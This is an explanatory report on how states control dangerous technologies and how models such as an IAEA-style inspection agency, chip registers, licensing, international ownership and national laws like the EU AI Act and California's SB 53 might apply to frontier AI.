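# Institutional models for controlling dangerous technologies applied to artificial intelligence

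## How states control dangerous technologies, and where AI stands

A control regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that states use, alone or together, to limit a technology. Most technologies are subject only to ordinary product and liability law. States go further with nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, medicines, aircraft and reactors, which they inspect, license or ban. In 1946 governments even discussed putting atomic energy under common ownership. Since 2023 politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) should also have a control regime, and which of these approaches it should follow.

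### What makes a technology dangerous

States bring a technology under a control regime mainly because of four properties. The first is the scale of harm, meaning how many people a single act or accident could kill or ruin. The second is irreversibility, since a regulator cannot recall an escaped pathogen as it can a faulty car. The third is dual use, meaning that the technology serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. An enrichment plant, for example, can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. The fourth is ease of spread, which determines how many people and places a regime would have to watch.

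AI has all four features to some degree, and much of the dispute is about how strongly it has them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes AI as dual-use, like nuclear technology, and its potential risks as societal in scale, because future models could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. AI can spread far more easily than uranium. A developer can publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a file. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model without contacting the developer, and nobody can recall the copies. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that by 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free tools let people run compressed versions of some models on consumer hardware.

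The physical inputs to AI are much harder to move. Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, on very large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power these chips supply, and by extension the chips themselves, is called compute. According to figures Gomes takes from the research group Epoch AI, the United States holds roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. Many proposals target chips and data centres rather than software because chips, like enriched uranium, come from few places and take up space.

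AI is also a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy as electricity is, which complicates efforts to control it. Hatz finds that critics of the nuclear comparison repeatedly raise this point, since nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. A rule that covered all AI would apply to hospital scheduling and spam filters as well as the systems its drafters considered dangerous.

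### The tools states already use

The terms "verification" and "licensing" recur in all the existing regimes. Verification means checking whether a party does what it agreed to do. Licensing means forbidding a product or activity until a regulator permits it, usually based on evidence the developer supplies. The table lists the main tools and the events that led governments to adopt or propose them.

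| Tool | Main examples | What it does | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957; Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 1997 | Inspectors visit sites and look for signs that a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons or making banned chemicals | IAEA: President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. OPCW: Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War |
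| Licensing | National regulators of medicines, aircraft and reactors | Keeps a product off the market, or a plant out of operation, until the regulator agrees | In the United States: more than 100 deaths from an untested medicine in 1937; crashes in the early years of commercial flight; the 1954 decision to let private firms build reactors |
| Joint ownership | Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | Would have given an international authority a monopoly of dangerous nuclear work; states never adopted it | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
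| Prohibition | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Bans a whole class of weapon, in this case without inspectors | The United States' decision in 1969 to give up its own biological weapons |
| Export control | Nuclear Suppliers Group; Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Supplier states agree on lists of sensitive goods and screen the buyers | Suppliers Group: India's nuclear test of 1974. Wassenaar: the end of the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc |
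| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1988 | Scientists sum up the evidence for governments and leave policy to them | Growing evidence of global warming |
| Standard-setting | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), under a convention of 1944 | States agree on common technical rules and apply them through their own regulators | The wartime growth of aviation and the prospect of mass civil flights across borders |

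Several of these tools followed a death toll or a weapons test that nobody could dispute. Governments created ICAO and the IPCC largely in anticipation of problems, but neither has the power to prohibit anything. Strong controls on AI before a disaster would therefore have few precedents, though the plans of 1946 came close because they were meant to prevent an arms race that had barely begun.

In practice states combine the tools. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the Wassenaar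 Arrangement, the Biological Weapons Convention and the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. They found the same exchange at the OPCW, which helps its members with peaceful chemistry. They also point out that the inspecting body can do little by itself. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

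### Seven models for an international institution

The fullest attempt to sort the proposals for AI is by Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*. They collected 49 proposals for new international bodies, along with 35 existing or historical institutions that the proposals commonly invoke and 24 that they thought writers had neglected. They sorted them all by function into seven models.

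1. Scientific consensus-building. A body of experts establishes what is known and stays out of policy. The IPCC is the usual pattern, and France and Canada had an AI version of it in mind in 2018 when they began planning what became the Global Partnership on AI.
2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting. Forums such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, bring states towards common positions, usually without binding them.
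3. Coordination of policy and regulation. ICAO's standard-setting belongs here. So does a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify countries and not companies: members would put up trade barriers against any country whose oversight of AI fell short.
4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions. This model takes in inspection, prohibition, export control and licensing, and it has attracted a large share of the AI proposals.
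5. Stabilisation and emergency response. The Financial Stability Board, which watches for weaknesses in world finance, is the common example. Bremmer and Suleyman have proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to do similar work for AI.
6. International joint research. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the mild form. At the far end lies joint ownership as the Baruch Plan conceived it, which Miotti has revived in a proposal for a single secure facility with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI.
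7. Distribution of benefits and access. Gavi does this for vaccines, and the IAEA's fuel bank does it, with conditions, for reactor fuel.

Because the sorting is by function, one organisation can appear in several categories. Maas and Villalobos cite the IAEA under coordination, enforcement and the distribution of benefits. They also cite a 1986 convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, which the agency administers, under emergency response. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" is therefore vague unless the speaker specifies a function. In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of the AI company OpenAI called for such a body with the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*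 (2024). The Elders, a group of former world leaders, also invoked the IAEA but wanted the new body to share AI's benefits with poorer countries as well.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) uses a different classification, with four models: a commission of experts, a standard-setting organisation that could also monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. According to the Carnegie paper, a single institution is unlikely to emerge, and the result will probably be a "regime complex" of several bodies with partly overlapping jobs.

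The catalogue covers only new international institutions, and Maas and Villalobos treat founding one as one of several routes. States can also apply existing international law to AI, adapt bodies they already have, or pass domestic laws that have effects abroad because foreign companies want access to the market. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have lately preferred extending old norms and institutions to creating new ones. National licensing, the main tool for medicines and aircraft, fits into their scheme only as a mechanism that an international body might use, yet most of the binding rules for AI developers have so far come from national and regional law.

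### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Hatz traces it to product safety law rather than arms control, and its structure supports this view. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by their use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices at the top level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

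The tier below the bans covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. Public authorities' existing systems have until August 2030 to comply. Europe has thus written detailed rules for high-risk AI, but nobody will have evidence of how they work for at least another year.

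The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, every provider placing a new model on the market has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the capacity to do harm at scale across the Union, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes this threshold as under review.

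Most of this is disclosure, or self-assessment that a regulator may later ask to see. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers. The office can now inspect the premises of companies under its direct supervision, order access to their AI systems and appoint independent auditors to help it. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover until it complies. These powers are for investigating suspected breaches, and they do not subject companies to routine outside audits.

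In the United States, three states have comparable statutes, and all three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires these developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employee whistleblowers. The law sets numerical thresholds for the "scale of harm" criterion, defining a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

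New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's model, but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write detailed rules. Under the section that the New York State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the statement as giving the company's identity, contact details and, for privately held firms, its owners. This is registration rather than licensing, because the company does not have to show that its model is safe.

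Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats the disclosure duties of California and New York. Starting in 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), reads the change as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the developer writes its own safety framework, so the audit is in good part a check of the company against its own promises. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, check compliance with obligations that states have negotiated with the agency.

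None of the four laws requires a company to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, whereas a drug maker needs permission before selling a drug. The closest equivalent is the EU's conformity assessment, which high-risk systems will have to pass before sale and which sometimes requires an outside body. It applies to listed uses and products, not to frontier models as such. The federal controls on the release of particular American models in 2026 came from the executive branch and are not based on these laws.

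### The positions, and where they part

People who think these laws are too weak disagree about what should come next. Some want an international agency to inspect AI developers or data centres, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Others think inspection would leave too much control in private or national hands, and call for a single international project to own the most advanced AI, or for a treaty banning such AI. Advocates of licensing would rather build on the national regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors.

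European ethicists have also made proposals that start from rights and public deliberation more than from weapons. Peter Kirchschläger, of the University of Lucerne, wants the United Nations to have an International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) to protect human rights. He uses the term "data-based systems" because he denies that such systems are intelligent. Other European institutes offer methods rather than proposing an agency. The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restriction before there is scientific proof of it. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects for parliaments and the public, and responsible innovation brings ethical reflection and affected people into the design of a technology from the start.

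Some critics reject all of them because they think AI is the wrong kind of thing for such a regime. Kaushik and Korda, whom Maas and Villalobos quote, compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". Howard objects more to the remedy than to the analogy, arguing that central control over frontier models would entrench the leading companies and favour anyone willing to steal from them.

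The camps disagree about how closely AI resembles the earlier technologies. Hatz argues that a comparison can teach something even where the two differ, but copying an institution requires a closer likeness than drawing a lesson from it. The camps also disagree about whether anyone can measure a model's danger before its release. Licensing depends on a reliable test, and training compute is a crude proxy for danger. Gomes notes that people can strip out a model's safety training with negligible computing power, far below any legal threshold. On verification, Stewart, another critic in the catalogue, holds that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they safeguard nuclear material, while supporters of an agency hope to verify compliance through chips and data centres. Even a workable system of checks needs states and companies willing to submit to it, and Drexel and Depp expect oversight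 that intense to be prohibitively hard to negotiate.

The fifth question is who would decide. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology, and its full membership elects the other 22, taking geographical balance into account. An AI agency with a similar board would give the United States and China a permanent say in the limits on their own industries, while most other countries would take turns holding the elected seats.

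## An international inspection agency on the nuclear model

The IAEA began as a scheme for sharing nuclear fuel and know-how, and it took decades to become the inspectorate people mean when they ask for "an IAEA for AI". States approved its statute in October 1956. The agency's two objectives under the statute, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, are to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. A country that wanted uranium, equipment or advice from the agency had to let in the agency's inspectors.

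The drafters imagined the agency as something like a bank for nuclear material, where members could deposit plutonium and enriched uranium. The agency would store the material around the world so that no country or region held a large share, and would allocate it to projects its Board had approved. Little came of the plan because states preferred to trade nuclear fuel directly, and inspection became the agency's larger job.

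### How the inspections work

Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency does not by itself oblige a country to open its nuclear industry to inspection. Under its statute, the agency inspects projects it has assisted, and anything else only when the states concerned request it. The general duty to accept inspection comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material.

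Under such an agreement the state declares how much material it has, where the material is, and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building. The operator then keeps accounts for each part of the plant, much as a warehouse does, and closes them with a physical stocktaking, usually once a year. The inspectors check the balance:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

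PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. The result, MUF, is the "material unaccounted for". It should be zero at a reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but it never is at a plant that processes powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error. Inspectors there ask whether the gap is larger than error can explain. They compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They also try to detect a loss before the state could turn the material into a weapon, which means within about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium fresh from processing, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

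The statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the nuclear material, and to the people who work with it. Officials of the host state may accompany them but may not delay them, and agency staff may not disclose industrial secrets. The agreements under the NPT are narrower and limit routine visits to points that the agency and the state have agreed in advance.

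Accounting of this sort can catch a state that diverts declared material, but it cannot find a plant the state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and in 1997 the agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in response. A state that signs one also reports its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared enrichment. The protocol is voluntary. Some 140 states have one in force, and for the others the agency can vouch only for the material they have declared.

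Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach, and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so no great power can veto a finding. In the Security Council, however, any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop its assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend a member's rights.

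### The bargain between states with and without weapons

The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, all of which had tested one before 1967. Under the treaty, other states accept inspection in exchange for peaceful technology, and all parties, including the five, commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five let inspectors into some civilian plants, though the treaty doesn't require it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that the IAEA's monitoring falls largely on regional powers and that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as invasive.

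The treaty also restricts trade. Parties may not export nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material, so a country that refuses inspectors has trouble buying a reactor. Diplomacy mattered at least as much. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the NPT's success to great powers that made it central to their foreign policy, guaranteed the security of states that complied and threatened those that did not. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were equally vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit further proliferation. Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

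The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Copying that division for AI would exempt the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers and therefore the most to inspect.

### Chips in place of uranium

Because finished models are easy to copy, the better comparison is between enriching uranium and training a model. Both need a scarce input, a large facility and a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed version of this comparison and is the source of most of the counterparts in the table.

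| Nuclear regime | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Fissile material | The most advanced AI chips |
| Declared facilities | Large data centres, and training runs above a compute threshold that developers announce in advance |
| Review of a plant's design | A risk assessment before a training run begins |
| Material accounting | A register that gives each chip a unique number and records every change of owner |
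| Seals and cameras | Features built into chips that confirm their location or limit how they connect to one another |
| On-site inspection | Audits of data centres, for example of racks chosen at random |
| Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Access to frontier models, computing capacity, training and money |
| Exports only under safeguards | Exports of advanced chips only to states that meet the agency's standards |

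Belfield argues that advanced chips are, if anything, easier to monitor than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Belfield estimates that a chip register could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). It would cover about one in every 400,000 chips, so it would exclude ordinary computers.

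Chips also go out of date quickly. A state can keep plutonium for decades, but a developer that loses its supply of new chips falls behind within a few years. An agency that could cut off the supply would therefore still have leverage over a country that had already bought many chips.

The comparison is weakest at the accounting stage. An inspector can learn most of what there is to know about uranium by weighing it, but counting chips shows only how much computing a country could do, not what it has done. Belfield proposes adding reports on how data centres use their chips. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips picked at random, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an unannounced training run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. O'Keefe, who is hopeful about such methods, concedes that nobody yet knows how well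 they would withstand an adversary with a state's resources.

The scheme depends on Belfield's stated assumption that the best models will keep needing far more compute than their predecessors. Better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would weaken the case for the scheme.

### The case for inspectors

The main argument for an agency is that rivals cannot restrain themselves on trust. A government that slows its own developers for safety loses ground if its rival carries on, and without inspection it cannot tell whether the rival has. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so shared norms soon break down. They do not expect professional codes or national rules to survive that pressure once AI affects the balance of power. Inspection makes cheating easier to discover, which gives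 each side a reason to hold back while the other does, although the temptation to cheat remains.

Belfield also answers three objections that critics raised in 2023 and 2024. The first is that states agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that testing models will supply the missing evidence. The second is that software is intangible. Belfield answers that although the finished model may be intangible, training it is a physical process, and on 2024 trends a training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The third, raised by some critics, is that the IAEA is a failure. Belfield cites assessments that credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting breaches. The second reply is the strongest because it rests on facts about buildings and power lines that anyone can check. The first is weaker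 because governments can read the same test results and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

The IAEA also started small, which supports the case for an AI agency. In the late 1950s and early 1960s its safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement behind today's inspections dates from the early 1970s. People who doubt that states would accept intrusive inspection of AI are comparing a new agency with one that has had almost seventy years to grow. But in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. An agency that took as long as the IAEA to acquire real powers would arrive too late for those systems.

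Some alternatives to shared inspection are worse and more extreme. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

### How four designs differ

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave their agency one paragraph. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, took Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" as a pattern and built a fuller scheme on three commitments: members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep dangerous capabilities from states outside the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version "NPT+". It would confine the technology to a few powers, set norms for how those powers use it, and compensate everyone else. Belfield proposes an International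 AI Agency and, behind it, a Secure Chips Agreement that would do the work of the NPT. (Belfield's scheme also includes national regulation and an American-led joint project to build frontier AI, which is a form of shared ownership more than of inspection.)

Proposals differ on what the agency should cover. OpenAI's would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and exempt everything below it from licences and audits. It would confine the agency to existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. O'Keefe would test models for dangerous capabilities before release and exclude those without any from the scheme. Belfield prefers a compute threshold, at the time around 10^26 operations, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. A compute threshold is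 a crude proxy, but it allows a regulator to step in before the model exists.

The powers of the inspectors vary even more. OpenAI's proposed agency could restrict deployment, so it would be stronger than the IAEA, which cannot order a country to switch off a power station. O'Keefe thinks states value their sovereignty too much to accept such an international regulator. Under *Chips for Peace*, a central organisation would publish standards and members would write them into national law. The organisation's experts would check on the members, and the members would review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services.

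Belfield's agency would build up gradually to direct inspection of companies and data centres. It would first compare what companies publish with what they have promised, then move to remote monitoring, and finally try out visits to data centres. Belfield warns that inspections are politically delicate even when technically possible. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

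NPT+ is the least demanding model. Tracking chips across borders is easier than monitoring what happens inside a laboratory, and the great powers would not have to open their laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a strength, because powerful states more readily support a regime that protects their lead. But NPT+ therefore does little about accidents or recklessness inside the leading countries, beyond whatever norms those countries agree among themselves. It resembles the export controls around the NPT more than it does the IAEA.

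A design also has to explain why states would obey, and OpenAI's statement does not. It suggests only that companies adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries follow. O'Keefe and Belfield both rely on restricting access to chips. A state that broke O'Keefe's rules would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier hardware and software. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that failed the agency's standards. Belfield admits that this would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the strict Western embargo on the Soviet bloc gave way to the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement once the Cold War threat had faded. They expect powerful states to be lenient with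 their allies and to let their own firms press for sales.

The benefits are supposed to win over countries that would bear the restrictions without having an AI industry. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash, and wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them. Many in the Global South feel that the IAEA's own programmes have fallen short, so an AI agency would have to offer more. It would also have to provide the benefits in a form that a government could not keep after leaving, as it could with chips and model weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour giving NPT+ members access over the internet to models that run elsewhere. This avoids the problem, but it leaves the recipient dependent on whoever owns the data centre, whereas a reactor is on the buyer's own soil.

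China is the hardest case for all of them. Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. O'Keefe leaves the question open, but points out that if China makes its own advanced chips, the scheme will be seriously weaker without it as a member. This is a large concession, because the threat to withhold chips works only against countries that cannot make them, and China is the country that the United States would most want to inspect. The IAEA's founders handled a similar problem by making the agency's statute depend on the main powers. It could not take effect until 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

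O'Keefe's scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development and their governments regulate them in good faith. If armies and intelligence agencies begin to build frontier models themselves, each government will have to accept checks on its own secret work. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because an inspector can count warheads without making them less destructive, while cyber weapons depend on secrecy and lose most of their value once a state lists them for an inspector. They find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute, and conclude that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, intrusive verification or an international monopoly is the most feasible course.

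Belfield's plan for reaching an agency started from requirements that developers notify the American government of large training runs, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind those requirements in January 2025. An agency would now have to build on the EU's AI Act and on state laws such as California's, none of which requires developers to accept foreign inspectors.

### Who asked for an agency in 2026

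In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman returned to the idea of an agency, and in May OpenAI supported an American-led body that would include China. The proposal departs from Belfield's expectation and would address O'Keefe's worry about Chinese chips, but it may not satisfy Beijing. According to Hatz, Boudreaux concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see an arrangement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

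In September, during the week of the UN General Assembly, OpenAI called for the US to lead the development of technical standards (Reuters, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). Several heads of AI companies had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the same appeal as a call for a coalition. Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, and again asked for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). An inspection agency would have to start with standards, because inspectors need them to check against. But a coalition that only set standards would lack the powers that Altman and his colleagues proposed in 2023.

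People who don't run AI companies have also supported an agency. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, backed one in September. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, calls for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, arguing that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority and that sharing AI's benefits is as necessary as preventing its dangers. Kirchschläger's IDA is also modelled on the IAEA.

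After the Seoul summit of 2024, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and a member of the Elders, restated that group's call for an international AI safety body. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, she complained that the commitments made at the summit were voluntary and that governments were struggling to keep up with the technology. She later wrote a paper with Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, while it oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The OPCW may be a closer match for AI than the IAEA, because its inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants, including plants in the United States and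 China.

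## International ownership or prohibition

An inspectorate leaves dangerous work with the states and companies that do it and checks on them. Some of the people most worried about AI think this is a mistake, however good the inspectors are, and would either hand the most dangerous work to a single international body or ban it. The case for international ownership goes back to 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and some of its officials proposed giving up national control of the technology.

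### Why the planners of 1946 rejected inspection alone

In early 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of its technical thinking. They reported to a committee headed by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants concluded that an agreement would fail if it relied on states promising not to build bombs and inspectors checking that they kept their word.

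The consultants started from the overlap between peaceful and military work. A power programme and a bomb programme need the same mines and much the same plants, and they diverge only at a late stage. A government that ran such plants for peaceful purposes would always be close to a bomb, and only its intentions would separate it from a violator. Rival governments would know this and keep plants of their own as a precaution. Inspectors would be working among states that had reasons to hide things and to suspect one another, and the consultants doubted that any police force could cope with the pressure. They estimated that a single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. They also expected few able scientists to want a career watching other people work, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they inspected.

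The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do its own research on explosives so that it knew what to look for. States and companies could keep the safer activities under licence, such as making medical isotopes and running small research reactors. Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, and nobody has to prove what it is for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would know and would have plants on their own soil.

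The argument about intentions applies well to AI. A company can use the same model to design drugs and to find security flaws in a rival country's computer systems, and the training run looks the same from outside whichever use is intended. The argument about ownership is harder to apply, because the authority's monopoly would have started with uranium mining, while AI's raw materials include published research and ordinary text.

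### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added that states that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The consultants had relied on early warning and said little about punishment. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the UN, so the veto was its main protection there.

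The timetable did not appeal to Moscow either. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and keep its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before setting up any system of control. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

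Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the negotiations Hatz summarises, attribute the failure to the start of the Cold War, governments' attachment to their sovereignty, excessive secrecy, and political manoeuvring inside the United States. They also think the attempt was less naive than it now looks. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led great powers to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have seemed extreme, and influential people considered giving up a monopoly on it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager draw on this precedent to revive the idea of international control for AI, but admit that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern example.

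According to Boudreaux, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. An AI version might avoid that problem because the leading AI developers are in two rival countries. Both governments would have to give something up, but neither would be promising to stay permanently behind the other. Timing may be the harder problem, since the American offer came after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and still failed within months.

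### A shared laboratory or an exclusive one

People who want a joint international AI project often call it a "CERN for AI", but they differ widely on what it should be. Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s to share the cost of particle accelerators. The laboratory publishes its results, does no military work, and leaves its members free to do physics at home. An AI laboratory modeled on CERN would give researchers from many countries access to computing power, perhaps for safety research. Companies would still train their own models, so the laboratory would add one more developer to the race.

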